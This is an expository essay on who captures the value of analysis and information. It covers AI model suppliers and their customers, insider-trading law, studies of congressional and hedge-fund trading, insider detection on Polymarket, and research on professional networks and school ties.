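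Suppose an analyst finds a better way to price flood insurance, which would raise an insurer's profit by $10 million a year. The next-best analyst could raise it by $9 million, so no insurer will pay the better one more than $1 million extra. If five insurers could use her method, they will bid against each other and she will get most of that million. If only one has the claims records the method requires, she has no other buyer, and the insurer can keep most of it. If all five eventually copy the method, they will probably cut their prices to compete for customers, so much of the $10 million will go to policyholders.

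Now suppose an AI model can work out the method for any insurer that asks. The analyst loses her bargaining position, but each insurer gains little from replacing its analyst because its rivals have done the same. An insurer with records that the others lack keeps its advantage, and may increase it, because the model can get more out of those records. The AI supplier's share of the gain depends on how good the next-best model is, just as the analyst's pay depended on how good the next-best analyst was.

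Analysts who work for a firm can protect themselves by leaving, which a model cannot do. When the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, according to Reuters, Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, sent executives to interview nearly all of its energy traders and analysts, and the people he hired shaped Citadel's commodities business for years. Their knowledge was still valuable without Enron, but they needed another firm's capital to use it. A firm that rents a model instead of hiring such people avoids the risk that they will resign, but its supplier may raise the price.

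### The difficulty of selling a conclusion

An analyst without capital could try to sell her conclusions to someone who has it. But as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

If the analyst who knew that a contract trading at $0.50 had a 70% chance of paying $1 has no money, she might offer her estimate to a fund for $500. The fund will want to know the estimate and how she reached it, since someone with a worthless estimate would make the same offer. But if she explains, the fund can buy the contracts without paying her, and if she refuses, it has no reason to believe her.

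She can get round this in several ways, but each requires something else. She can build up a record of correct forecasts, which takes years. She can accept a share of the fund's profit instead of a fee, which requires a contract she can enforce and some way to check the fund's trades. She may be able to patent an invention, but she can't patent a probability estimate such as 70%. Or she can keep her forecast to herself and trade on it, but then she again needs capital.

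Arrow's argument also concerns what happens after the first sale. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, emphasise that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Producers of information earn a return only if something limits copying or use, such as patents, copyright, secrecy, monopoly or the difficulty of drawing useful conclusions from a large number of documents. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect AI to remove much of that difficulty. For example, a specialist newsletter that people pay for to understand public filings would lose its readers if a model could explain the filings equally well.

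They conclude that the value of information will go increasingly to those who already have capital and market power, because only they can use it on a large scale and keep others from doing so. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", a few firms or even one would hold most of it. They propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain jointly with AI companies over the use of their work.

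The paper argues for a position and does not measure who has gained so far. Its mechanism is plausible for information that AI companies can copy, such as articles and scientific papers. That mechanism alone is not enough to produce the extreme outcome, because AI companies' own output is also easy to copy. Vincent and colleagues note that some AI companies try to train their models on the output of a leading competitor's model. If that works well, the leader will struggle to keep the value of its own analysis.

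### AI suppliers and their customers

AI suppliers can partly avoid Arrow's problem because they sell the ability to analyse instead of a particular conclusion. A bank can test a model on last year's loans, whose outcomes it knows, and then pay for each new application the model assesses. The test lets the bank check the model's quality without the supplier having to reveal how it works.

The price of this ability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a widely used test of general knowledge. The price per million tokens (the word fragments suppliers charge for) fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Customers content with GPT-3.5's performance kept nearly all of the benefit. A supplier can charge a high price only for what its competitors can't yet do,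 and it has to keep spending to stay ahead.

However, many customers do pay for the newest models. IBTimes UK cites analysts' estimates that Anthropic's revenue will be $54.7 billion in 2026 and $130 billion in 2027. Aschenbrenner, an investor with a large stake in the company, is far more optimistic. His letter projects that by the end of 2027 Anthropic could be earning at a rate of $1.2 trillion a year, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions.

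AI suppliers' revenue overstates their gain, because they pay much of it to the owners of chips and data centres, which are complementary assets in Teece's sense. Dina reports that Aschenbrenner is betting on Anthropic and expects Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to lose its protection from competitors. He is forecasting how AI suppliers and chip makers will divide the gain, and he could be wrong even if AI develops as he expects. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* argues that Anthropic may not be able to keep its margins, since Google or OpenAI might compete its profits away. It adds that a state would probably take control of any firm that came to dominate the economy.

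*Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, examines how long such competition might last. It finds fierce competition among the leading suppliers, but a cost structure that could favour a few large ones, because training a model is expensive while each additional use costs little. If training costs $10 billion and each task takes $1 of computing, a supplier that performs 10 billion tasks breaks even at $2 each, while one that performs 1 billion needs $11. The larger supplier can charge $5 and make a good profit, while its smaller competitor would lose money at that price. Korinek and Vipra also worry that a supplier operating at more than one stage of the chain, such as a cloud company that makes models or a model company that sells finished applications, can favour its own products.

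A supplier can also refuse to sell. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a popular programming tool, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX by then owned a competing model developer. Cursor has its own customers and software, but part of what it sells depends on other companies' models. Governments can restrict access to models too (see the section on regulators).

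Such a threat is weaker when the customer has good alternatives. A customer that can switch to an equally good model loses a few weeks of work, while one that depends on a single supplier could lose its business. The same applies to credit. Hedgeweek reports that JPMorgan withdrew its lending to Aschenbrenner's fund after July, and the fund has since been working with a smaller specialist broker.

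### Cheap models and small funds

Professionals interviewed for Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* said that building a model had never been the main obstacle for newcomers. JPMorgan's asset management arm takes roughly the opposite view, that cheap models should be letting newcomers in because analysis was what kept them out. Its outlook for late 2026, which the article quotes, credits AI-assisted programming and rented computing with lowering barriers for new managers.

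Amadeo Alentorn, who runs $30 billion in computer-driven share strategies at Jupiter Asset Management, said that his firm had collected data live for 20 years, so when it tests a strategy on the past, it knows exactly what information it would have had each day. It also uses records of its own trades, which nobody sells, to estimate what tomorrow's trades will cost. A newcomer with an equally good model would have to guess its trading costs, and an error of a fraction of a per cent can turn a small expected profit into a loss.

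Chris Taylor of a London trading firm said that AI was useful for carrying out experienced researchers' ideas but poor at producing its own, because it had learned from a lot of bad research on alpha and hardly any good research. He also warned that signals found with AI often improve a strategy far more in simulations than in live trading, even when researchers take the usual precautions.

These opinions come from people whose firms benefit if newcomers stay out, or if investors believe they will. Some evidence points the other way. One person working alone won Metaculus's cup, and Aschenbrenner entered the industry with $100 million, a handful of staff and no twenty-year archive. But the cup was a forecasting contest, and Aschenbrenner made a few large bets on a theme instead of thousands of small ones. Cheap models may help most with strategies that need good judgement and little proprietary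 data. Counting how many small funds have started since the tools appeared, and how many have survived, would provide more convincing evidence than either side's examples.

Large funds can also spread the cost of the best models over more assets. Hindustan Times reports that the 28 employees of Situational Awareness spend about $20 million a year on AI, or roughly $700,000 each. For a fund with $10 billion, this is 0.2% of its assets, so AI has to add only 0.2 percentage points to its yearly return to pay for itself. For a fund with $50 million, the same spending would be 40% of its assets. The small fund will buy less, and if an edge comes from expensive use of AI, cheap access to last year's model will not help it much.

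### Why a supplier might sell its analysis

For most kinds of analysis, a company with the best model makes more money by renting it to others than by keeping it for its own use. A model that saves one delivery company $1 million by planning its routes will save the next about as much, so the supplier can charge thousands of them. To use the model only in its own business, the supplier would have to buy vans and find delivery customers, then set up another business in every other industry where the model is useful.

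Trading is different because a forecast earns less in total when competing funds share it. A forecast that would earn $100 million for the only fund that had it might earn ten competing funds $5 million each. Its supplier would do better to trade on it or sell it to a single fund. The models on general sale are therefore likely to be good at analysis that stays useful when everybody has it. Dan Morillo, formerly head of equity quantitative research at Citadel, made a similar point in a 2024 remark that Hedgeweek repeats. He said that AI gives its users the consensus, while traders make money by differing from it.

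A large supplier might not find even an excellent trading model worth running, because such a model's capacity is limited. If Anthropic kept a tenth of its expected 2026 revenue as profit, it would make about $5.5 billion, while the more skilled manager in the earlier capacity example could make at most $2.5 billion a year. Earning that trading profit would also require tens of billions of dollars of capital, and the trading could lose money in any month, whereas customers pay for a model whether or not its advice turns out well.

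The supplier could also do both, selling an older model and keeping the newest for itself. This would make sense whenever its own use of the newest model was worth more than the sales it gave up. Competition limits how long it can delay selling the newest model, since customers will leave if another supplier offers something better. A supplier far ahead of its competitors could wait much longer, and the models on sale would then be a poor guide to how much it could gain from its analysis.

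Trading would also make the supplier compete with some of its best customers. Banks and funds use models to work on research, contracts and planned takeovers, and they would be reluctant to continue if they suspected the supplier was trading on what they typed.

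## Privileged information

A bank that types the details of a planned takeover into an AI model gives the model's supplier information that hardly anyone outside the deal could have worked out. If the supplier trades on it, the profit comes from access, no matter how capable the AI that places the trade is. One way to separate access from skill is to imagine giving a rival the same documents. Only the advantage that the supplier would still have comes from skill.

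### Car parks, experts and briefings

Some firms count the cars in retailers' car parks from satellite photographs and sell the counts to hedge funds. Anyone may buy the photographs, so they are public information. But a fund that pays $500,000 a year for the counts may beat a better analyst who can't afford them, and it would lose much of its advantage if she had them too. Expensive public information can therefore favour the rich much as privileged information favours the well placed. Interpreting the counts still takes some skill, because 10% more cars in April may mean only that Easter fell later this year.

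Funds also pay experts to talk to them. A retired supermarket manager who explains how chains order their stock is selling general knowledge that helps a fund interpret public facts, whereas a doctor who reveals unpublished results from a drug trial is selling secret information. In 2014, a New York jury convicted Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund firm SAC Capital, of trading on secret results from an Alzheimer's trial. He had got them from a doctor he consulted for a fee.

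An investor briefed by a legislator can trade profitably with almost no analysis. *Capitalizing on Capitol Hill* (Huang 2016) describes trading in USG, a building-materials company that faced an estimated $5.5 billion in asbestos lawsuits. On 15 November 2005, its shares traded at twice their normal volume and rose almost 5%, without any news about the company. The next day, the Senate majority leader announced a plan for a $140 billion fund to relieve such companies of their asbestos liabilities. The timing suggests a leak, though it does not show who knew.

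At the other extreme, an analyst might combine shipping records, job advertisements and court filings so well that she becomes as sure of a takeover as the directors planning it, but she has still inferred it. Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a New York printer in the 1970s, is harder to classify. He handled takeover documents that left the companies' names blank, worked out the names from the other details, and made about $30,000 by buying the targets' shares. His deduction took skill, but it relied on documents that almost nobody else could see.

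### How American law draws the line

American insider-trading law mainly prohibits trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty of trust. The accuracy of the information doesn't decide whether the trade is illegal, and a director who breaches this duty breaks the law even if the trade loses money. An analyst who infers the same information from public records may trade on it freely.

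The Supreme Court overturned Chiarella's conviction in 1980 because he owed no duty to the shareholders who sold to him. In 1997 it closed most of this gap in the case of James O'Hagan, a lawyer who bought shares in a company that his firm's client planned to take over. The court held that he could be guilty of deceiving his firm and its client, who had trusted him with the secret. On that reasoning, an AI supplier that promised a bank confidentiality and then traded on the bank's takeover plans would probably break the law too. A stricter rule covers takeover bids made directly to shareholders and can apply without any breach of duty.

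People who receive tips are liable only if the source broke a duty for personal benefit and they knew or should have known it. Raymond Dirks, a Wall Street analyst, learned from a former employee of an insurance company that it was committing an enormous fraud, and some of his clients sold their shares before the public found out. In 1983, the Supreme Court cleared Dirks because his source had wanted to expose the fraud, not to gain from it, so his clients could lawfully use what he told them.

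Political secrets show most clearly how much the legality of trading on information depends on duty. As Huang explains, neither members of Congress nor the hedge funds they tipped off owed a duty to the companies whose shares the funds traded. Most people also believed that members owed no duty of confidence to the source of their information. Jerke, in *Cashing in on capitol hill*, asked whether selling such information to hedge funds was insider trading and answered "Most likely not." In April 2012, the Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act made clear that officials do owe such a duty. A tip that was probably legal before the Act could now lead to prosecution, even though the information was no more accurate.

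### Gains that add nothing to output

In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained why people will pay for early knowledge that benefits no one else. He distinguished discovery, which reveals something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will soon know. Suppose a frost has ruined part of the coffee harvest and the news will reach the market tomorrow. A trader who hears today buys 1,000 sacks at $200 each and sells them tomorrow at $300. She gains $100,000 at the expense of the people who sold to her, and her trade produces no extra coffee.

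Competing to learn news first can even make society poorer. If five firms each spend $15,000 trying to hear about the frost first, they use up $75,000 worth of work and equipment to decide which of them gets the $100,000. The races between fast traders in London are similar.

Early information adds to output when it reaches someone who can act on it, such as a grower who still has time to protect his trees. But Hirshleifer showed that publishing it early can do harm. Two farmers might agree to share their harvests in case one fails. If a forecast published before they agree reveals whose harvest will fail, the lucky farmer will refuse, and neither can insure against a failed harvest.

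Hirshleifer's argument implies that inventors can also profit by investing before others learn what they know. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years in lawsuits that earned him little. Since he knew before almost anyone else how much cheaper cotton would be to process, he could have bought land suitable for growing it, which would have required capital but not a patent.

Someone seeking power can use money taken from other traders as well as money earned by making something useful, so estimates of how much AI adds to the economy are a poor guide to how much a well-placed user could gain from it. Officials can also create the events that others pay to foresee. Huang warns that officials might intervene too often, or write tax rules that expire and need renewing, because both create demand for advance information.

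### Members of Congress as investors

Access to privileged information may not be enough to make members of Congress excellent investors. Two studies by Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues reported that senators' trades beat the market by 12% a year and House members' purchases by 6%, but *Capitol Losses* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2013) found that the evidence was much weaker than these numbers suggest. The 12% was the largest of eight estimates, at most three of which were statistically significant, and four senators had made nearly half of the trades. In the House, the shares that members sold went on to do as well as those they bought.

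Eggers and Hainmueller then reconstructed the portfolios of 422 members from 2004 to 2008. By the end of 2008, $100 invested like the average member's portfolio was worth $69, compared with $80 in an index fund. Members trailed the market by 2% to 3% a year. The paper found no statistically significant positive return in any of 22 subgroups, each tested in four ways. Chen and Sacerdote (2026), in *Capital in the Capitol*, similarly found that members and their families at best matched the market from 2012 to 2023. Their holdings followed professional recommendations, and their timing largely followed the mood of small investors on social media.

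Congressional leaders may be an exception. *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) compares members of Congress who became party leaders with similar members who did not. Both groups were unimpressive investors beforehand, but afterwards the leaders' trades beat their peers' by 47 percentage points a year. Stock-picking talent is an unlikely explanation, because the leaders had shown none before their promotion.

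*Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (2025), a summary by the study's authors, reports that leaders' trades predicted news that company executives would have known in advance, such as dividend increases, but not outside shocks such as lawsuits. A brilliant analyst should have predicted at least some of both. Leaders also did better when their party controlled their chamber. Companies whose shares they bought later won more government contracts, including more without competition, and the leaders' party became more likely to vote for bills that helped those companies.

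So some of the leaders' advantage may come from power rather than foresight. They resemble the official who could buy the one-dollar contract and then make the event happen. Wei and Zhou's records do not show that any leader arranged a contract to raise a share price. But on this evidence, political position produced investment returns, while the claim about analysis requires the reverse.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only twenty lawmakers traded both before and after becoming leaders, so a few very profitable purchases could change the average a lot. The 47 points also cover only the shares that leaders traded, which may be a small part of what they owned.

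The results for Congress as a whole and for its leaders can both be right. If twenty of the 422 members did 47 points better and the rest did not change, the average for all 422 would rise by only 2.2 points, which is about the margin of error in Eggers and Hainmueller's main estimate. Their study found no advantage when it looked at leaders separately, but it counted committee chairs as leaders and covered only five years, and one House leader's only stock lost almost all its value.

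Ordinary members may do well where they have particular connections. Eggers and Hainmueller (2014), in *Political Capital*, found that members' investments in companies based in their own districts or states beat the market by about 3% a year, but the rest of their portfolios did badly enough to outweigh this gain. Unlike Wei and Zhou, they found no sign that powerful members did especially well with local companies, or that members timed these trades well. They suggest that the members resembled well-informed analysts, perhaps helped by knowing local executives (see the section on professional networks).

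The other members presumably sometimes hear valuable secrets too. Eggers and Hainmueller think that most do not trade on them because the profit is not worth the risk of a scandal that could end their careers. Many may also be poor investors who do not see how a secret will affect a share price.

### Hedge funds with lobbyists

Hedge fund managers don't answer to voters, and they know how to trade. Huang and his co-author Meng Gao studied funds from 1999 to 2012 and identified those connected to lobbyists, many of them former legislators. The connected funds' holdings in shares sensitive to political decisions beat the market by 0.56% to 0.93% a month, or roughly 7% to 12% a year.

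Gao and Huang compared each group's political holdings with its other holdings, in case the connected managers were better at picking shares in general or political shares did well for everybody. The connected funds' extra return on political shares was still 0.69 to 0.89 percentage points a month higher than other funds'. This comparison can't rule out that managers who hired lobbyists were also better at analysing politics from public sources.

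The STOCK Act helps to separate these explanations. In their published article, Gao and Huang report that the connected funds' advantage on political shares fell significantly after the Act took effect. Managers who were merely good at reading public bills should have kept their advantage. But the Act became law in April 2012 and the data end that year, leaving less than nine months of data after the change.

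If Gao and Huang are right, the funds made more from political secrets than most of the politicians who learned those secrets first. A secret seems to be worth most to someone who has the capital and skill to trade on it and little to lose by doing so.

### Skill and profit on prediction markets

Polymarket, the largest prediction market, records every trade on a public blockchain, which should make it easier to study who profits from knowledge. Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026) examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains how they tested for skill. They kept the events, prices, sizes and timing of an account's trades but chose at random, for each event, whether it had bought or sold. They repeated this 10,000 times and counted the account as a skilled winner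 if its real profit was higher than in at least 95% of the random versions. By this test, 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners.

About 5% of unskilled accounts could pass such a test by luck, so the 3.14% is weak evidence on its own. Dividing the events at random into two sets gives better evidence. Of the accounts that seemed skilled in the first set, 44% seemed skilled again in the second. If unskilled accounts pass 5% of the time, at least two fifths of the accounts that seemed skilled in the first set must have had a real advantage.

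The Wall Street Journal analyzed 1.6 million accounts and found that 0.1% of them took 67% of the profits. Those accounts, fewer than 2,000 in all, made nearly half a billion dollars, while more than 70% of users lost money. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues report a similar concentration, with the top 1% of profitable users taking 76.5% of profits. If slightly under 30% of accounts are profitable, that top 1% is about 0.3% of all accounts.

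| Group of Polymarket accounts | Share of accounts | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest winners (The Wall Street Journal) | 0.1% | 67% |
| Top 1% of profitable users (Akey and colleagues) | About 0.3% | 76.5% |
| Skilled winners and market makers (Gómez-Cram and colleagues) | About 3.2% | Just over 30% |
| Lucky winners (Gómez-Cram and colleagues) | 29% | 69% |

The 3.14% and the 0.1% measure different things. Someone who makes 500 separate $10 bets at even odds and wins 280 of them gains $600, and the chance of doing at least that well by luck alone is less than 1%. Someone who puts $200,000 on a single contract at 20 cents and wins gains $800,000, and the chance of that happening by luck is one in five if the price was fair. The first result is much better evidence of skill, but the second bettor is far more likely to be among the biggest winners. According to ForkLog's *Researchers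 Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, only 12% of the most profitable accounts in Gómez-Cram and colleagues' data were skilled.

The other 88% were not necessarily guessing. An account that trades in one event can't pass the test, because about half of the random versions will reproduce its result. The French trader known as Théo, who won tens of millions of dollars by backing Donald Trump in 2024, had paid for private polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote. The polls were both an original method and expensive information, but one election is too little evidence to show that the method works.

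Many of the largest winners profit by setting prices faster and more carefully than casual bettors do, without needing to foresee events. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, and that inside information probably did not explain the largest fortunes. One professional told The Wall Street Journal that he changes his offers 30 times a second. One firm pays more than $200,000 a year for live data, AI coding agents and servers.

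### Finding insiders in trading records

A trading record shows what someone bought, when and at what price, but not why. Nechepurenko notes that the skill test can't distinguish a trader who is good at pricing basketball bets from one who uses classified information. It also misses an insider who trades on one secret and then stops. Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore searched separately for accounts that opened shortly before an event, bet heavily on it and then stopped trading, and they flagged 1,950. crypto.news reports that these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did. Nobody has published how many of the 1,950 had inside information.

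In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an American soldier, with using classified information about the January operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 from thirteen Polymarket trades. The profit of one flagged account matches this sum to the dollar. But the trades alone could not show the central claim of the charge, that Van Dyke had access to the plans.

Nechepurenko proposes his own measure, which gives the share of a contract's total price movement that came before the news:

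leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

If a contract opens at $0.10, reaches $0.40 before the news and finally pays $1, the leakage score is 0.30/0.90, or one third. A high score can help investigators find suspicious markets, but it does not prove a leak, because excellent public analysis would also raise the price early.

*Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026), by the non-profit research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, looks for suspicious habits among 12,355 accounts that placed "longshot" bets of at least $2,500 on a contract priced at 35 cents or less. The collective uses the term "Orca" for an account that bets on very few topics and wins at least 75% of its longshots. It found 556 Orcas, more than half of which placed their first longshot within two days of the account being opened. According to the press release, *Prediction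 market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, 152 of the Orcas were active in military markets and had won more than $8 million.

The Orcas' average return of 132% is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of it follows from how Orcas are defined. Anyone who wins 75% of equal bets at 35 cents earns 114%, and cheaper contracts return even more. Some people will also qualify as Orcas by luck. If a thousand people each placed four such bets at fair prices, about 126 of them would win at least three.

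The collective's finding for all military longshots is more convincing, because it includes losing bets as well as winning ones. At fair prices, no more than about 35% of these bets should succeed, but the collective found in April that 52% had. But the bets are not independent. One unexpected air strike can make hundreds of them pay off at once, so a few surprises could raise the success rate considerably without any leak.

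Telling insiders from good forecasters usually requires knowing the traders' identities. *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that Polymarket's rival Kalshi now checks the employment of traders in some markets. Polymarket's international platform does not ask customers to identify themselves, and the collective could often trace money only as far as a company that pools thousands of customers' funds.

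### When inference can replace a secret

Machines can already profit from other people's secrets without learning them directly. In the collective's data on major military events, Orcas bet first, then large traders and partly automated accounts followed. The followers may have been copying the Orcas or reacting to the same rumours. If they were copying, they only needed to recognise an informed bet. The collective found that the followers took most of the overall profits because they had far more money. But this kind of inference only works if somebody with a secret places a bet, and the bet also spreads the secret, since a foreign army could watch the same trades.

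The one-dollar contract shows how much of an insider's profit better analysis could take. The insider made $6,250 when the price started at $0.50, and could make as much by selling if the event was not going to happen. If analysts have already pushed the price to $0.70, the insider makes $2,250 when the event happens and $12,250 when it doesn't, which averages $5,250 if the event has a 70% chance. The analysts have taken only $1,000 of the insider's profit, and earning the rest still requires knowing the outcome.

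Now suppose the public records contain much better clues, and a machine that reads them all can correctly put the chance at 95%. An insider who trades after the machine can expect to make only about $1,190. Machine inference can therefore replace most of a secret's value, but only when the secret leaves public traces, such as the cars parked outside a busy shop. An official who has told nobody what she will decide leaves very little to analyse, and if she hasn't decided yet, there is no secret to find.

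A secret loses value when public analysis already predicts what it reveals, as in Shimao's model. But better analysis can make a different secret far more valuable. Suppose one of 1,000 companies is about to receive a takeover bid, and a machine reading public records can narrow the targets to 20 equally likely candidates. A trader hears privately that the target is in Denver, where ten of the 1,000 companies are based. With the machine's list alone, each candidate has a 5% chance of being the target, and with the private information alone, each Denver company has a 10% chance. If only one of the 20 candidates is in Denver, a trader with both knows the target.

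Banks, ministries and large companies hold many facts like the Denver rumour, each of little use alone. Like the insurer with its own claims records, they may therefore gain more from such a machine than outsiders do.

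## Professional networks and trust

The trader who heard that a takeover target was in Denver presumably knew somebody who could tell her. Secrets often reach outsiders through ties, meaning lasting relationships such as those between former classmates, old colleagues, or a banker and a client. Ties can also bring opportunities and make people more willing to act on advice. Suppose a banker went to university with the woman who is now finance director of a shipping company. She might mention over dinner that orders are weak, or invite his bank to bid for a loan before she approaches anyone else. He might warn her that the company is borrowing too much, and she might act on the warning without checking his sums because she trusts him.

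Analysis can replace some of the facts that people get from professional contacts, for instance if port records show that a company's orders are weak. It helps less with opportunities, because a bank that correctly predicts that a company will need a loan still has to be invited to bid. The heirs who ran Swedish companies despite low test scores probably had opportunities of this kind.

Being believed is the hardest to replace. Good analysis can persuade a listener who has the time and skill to check it, but trust matters most when the listener has neither. Trust also solves Arrow's problem, because a fund that already trusted the analyst of the one-dollar contract would pay for her estimate of 70%.

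Even partial belief is worth a lot in trading. Suppose the fund gives her an even chance of being right and assumes that otherwise the market price of $0.50 is right. It then puts the chance of payment at 60% and buys 5,000 contracts instead of 10,000, at an average of $0.55. If she is right, its expected gain is $750, three quarters of what it would be if the fund believed her completely. If she is right but the fund gives her only a one-in-ten chance, its expected gain falls to $190.

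### Linking groups that do not talk

The sociologist Ronald Burt uses the term "structural hole" for a gap between groups that rarely talk to each other. In *Structural Holes* (1992), he argued that people with contacts on both sides of such a gap gain information and control. They gain information because members of one group mostly know the same things, so a second contact in the same group adds little. *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2011) connects this to Mark Granovetter's 1973 argument that acquaintances are useful because they move in different circles from ours and hear different news.

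A person gains control by being the only link between others. If a property agent is the only person who knows both a landowner thinking of selling and several developers looking for land, she can choose which developer to introduce, and when. She loses this control if the landowner meets the developers at a party.

Having contacts in many separate groups involves the trade-off in Aral and Van Alstyne's title, because people usually talk less to distant contacts than to close ones. A close colleague might pass on 50 pieces of news a month, five of them new to the listener, while an acquaintance at another company might pass on four, three of them new. A larger share of the acquaintance's news is new, but the colleague still supplies more new items.

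In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. Of 514 working relationships among 89 senior managers, only 15 directly linked people in different business units. Burt asked managers with whom they discussed their work, and scored each manager's network on an index he calls constraint, which goes up to 100. A manager with many separate contacts gets a low score, and one with a few contacts who mostly talk to each other gets a high score.

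| | Low constraint | High constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a promotion or above-average raise | 68% | 28% |
| Average rating of the manager's best idea, out of 5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Share of ideas that both judges dismissed | 14% | 43% |

The chances of promotion are predictions for managers of the same age with scores of 10 and 100. The figures for ideas are for roughly the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring thirds of managers. Executives with ten more points of constraint than similar colleagues also had salaries about $6,900 lower, though Burt found no such relation among the most junior managers.

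Burt asked managers for the one change they would make to improve the supply chain. Two senior managers rated the 455 answers without knowing who had written them. Higher-ranking and better-educated managers received higher ratings, but these differences disappeared when Burt compared managers with similar networks. He also had grades from the company's leadership course for 114 managers. Their networks predicted the ratings, but their grades did not.

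Contacts predicted whose ideas the bosses valued, and a rough measure of ability did not, which is some evidence against the claim that better analysis brings power. Burt thinks an idea is worth what its audience thinks it is worth, however sophisticated the analysis behind it. An idea that is ordinary in one group can impress another, which he calls "creativity as an import-export business".

Burt acknowledges that the ratings may partly reflect the judges' own concerns. Both judges ran large business units and needed to coordinate with others, so they may have preferred ideas from people who knew several units. Networks, rank, education and the other measures together explained only 15% of the variation in ratings.

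Most good ideas also led to no action. Ten months later, Burt showed the new head of the supply chain 100 of the most promising ones. As far as this manager knew, only 16 of the people who proposed them had tried to win support for their idea. Managers had mostly discussed their ideas with close colleagues, who were easy to talk to but already knew much the same things.

### Position or ability

Burt warns that his results do not show that networks cause success. He writes, "Networks do not act, they are a context for action." An able manager may attract contacts throughout a company because people want her help, and her ability may also win her a promotion. Burt counted promotions from the year after his survey, so they cannot have created the networks he measured, but ability could still explain both.

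*Towards a Causal Theory and Test of Network Effects* (Hernandez, Lee and Shaver, 2022) separates the effect of a biotechnology company's network position from the effect of its ability. A company's position can change without any action of its own, for instance when another firm buys one of its partners. If a company becomes more inventive by linking partners that have no ties to each other, it should benefit no matter who created the gap between them. As in earlier research, companies with more gaps among their partners were more innovative, as measured by patents. But this was true only when the gaps came from the companies' own actions rather than those of other firms.

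The most capable companies may both choose varied partners and invent more, while the gaps themselves have no effect. Or a gap may help only a company that is ready to use it. Under either explanation, putting a mediocre analyst in a well-connected position would achieve little. However, this result is about companies and may not hold for managers.

Burt's index has a separate problem, which is visible in its formula:

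C = Σ_j (p_j + Σ_q p_q p_qj)²

Here p_j is the share of a manager's contact time that goes to person j. The second part adds indirect contact with j through each other person q, where p_qj is the share of q's own contact time that goes to j. Burt multiplies the result by 100. If all relationships are equally strong, and we ignore a final adjustment that keeps scores from exceeding 100, the formula gives these scores:

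| | Contacts do not know each other | Contacts all know each other |
|---|---|---|
| 4 contacts | 25 | 77 |
| 8 contacts | 12.5 | 44 |

Someone with four contacts who don't know each other has a constraint score of 25, and adding four more separate contacts halves it to 12.5. In *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, Johnson and Sasson (2026) simulated more than 80,000 networks to see what the index mostly measures. Nearly all the variation in scores came from how many contacts people had and how evenly they divided their time among them. Whether the contacts knew each other hardly mattered. Johnson and Sasson take no position on Burt's theory, but much of the evidence for it may show only that people with more contacts do better. In the company Burt studied, executives had 12.6 contacts on average and the most junior managers had 3.4.

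Burt himself later questioned whether brokers, the people who link separate groups, do well mainly because they hear more. If that were the main reason, managers with well-connected colleagues should also benefit, because they would hear their colleagues' news second-hand. *Neighbor Networks*, a Chicago Booth article on this later work, suggests that dealing with varied people makes managers better at combining ideas and finding support for them. If so, part of a broker's advantage is a skill learned from her contacts, which other people might learn in another way.

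### School ties and company secrets

School ties make it easier to study cause and effect, because people rarely choose a university for the share tips they might later get from classmates. In *The Small World of Investing*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2008) studied American mutual fund managers who had attended the same universities as company directors. The managers invested more heavily in those directors' companies, and these holdings outperformed their others by up to 7.8% a year.

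*School Ties and Mutual Fund Success*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of "Mr. Smith", a fund manager with a Harvard MBA. From October 1995, he bought 233,000 shares in Cummins, an engine maker with Harvard connections. The company then announced two joint ventures and record sales, and by June 1997 its shares had risen 72%. This example proves little on its own, because the American stock market rose by about half over the same period.

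The average result across many managers is much better evidence, but it does not show what managers learned through their ties. Most of the extra return came around company announcements, so managers may have known the news in advance. Or they may have been good judges of their former classmates. A manager who remembers a director as unusually capable could correctly expect good results and buy the company's shares without any inside information.

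A later study by the same researchers, *Sell-Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010), separates these explanations better. It examined analysts at brokerage firms, who publish recommendations to buy or sell shares. An analyst's recommendations did up to 6.60% a year better for companies where the analyst had attended the same university as a senior executive. In 2000, the United States adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which generally bars companies from giving important information to favoured analysts or investors before everyone else. The advantage was 9.36% a year before the rule and nearly zero after it.

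The rule changed what executives could tell analysts in private, but not where anyone had studied, how clever the analysts were or how well they could judge a classmate's character. If the advantage had come from any of the last three, it should have survived. It disappeared, which is strong evidence that analysts had mainly gained facts from their ties to executives.

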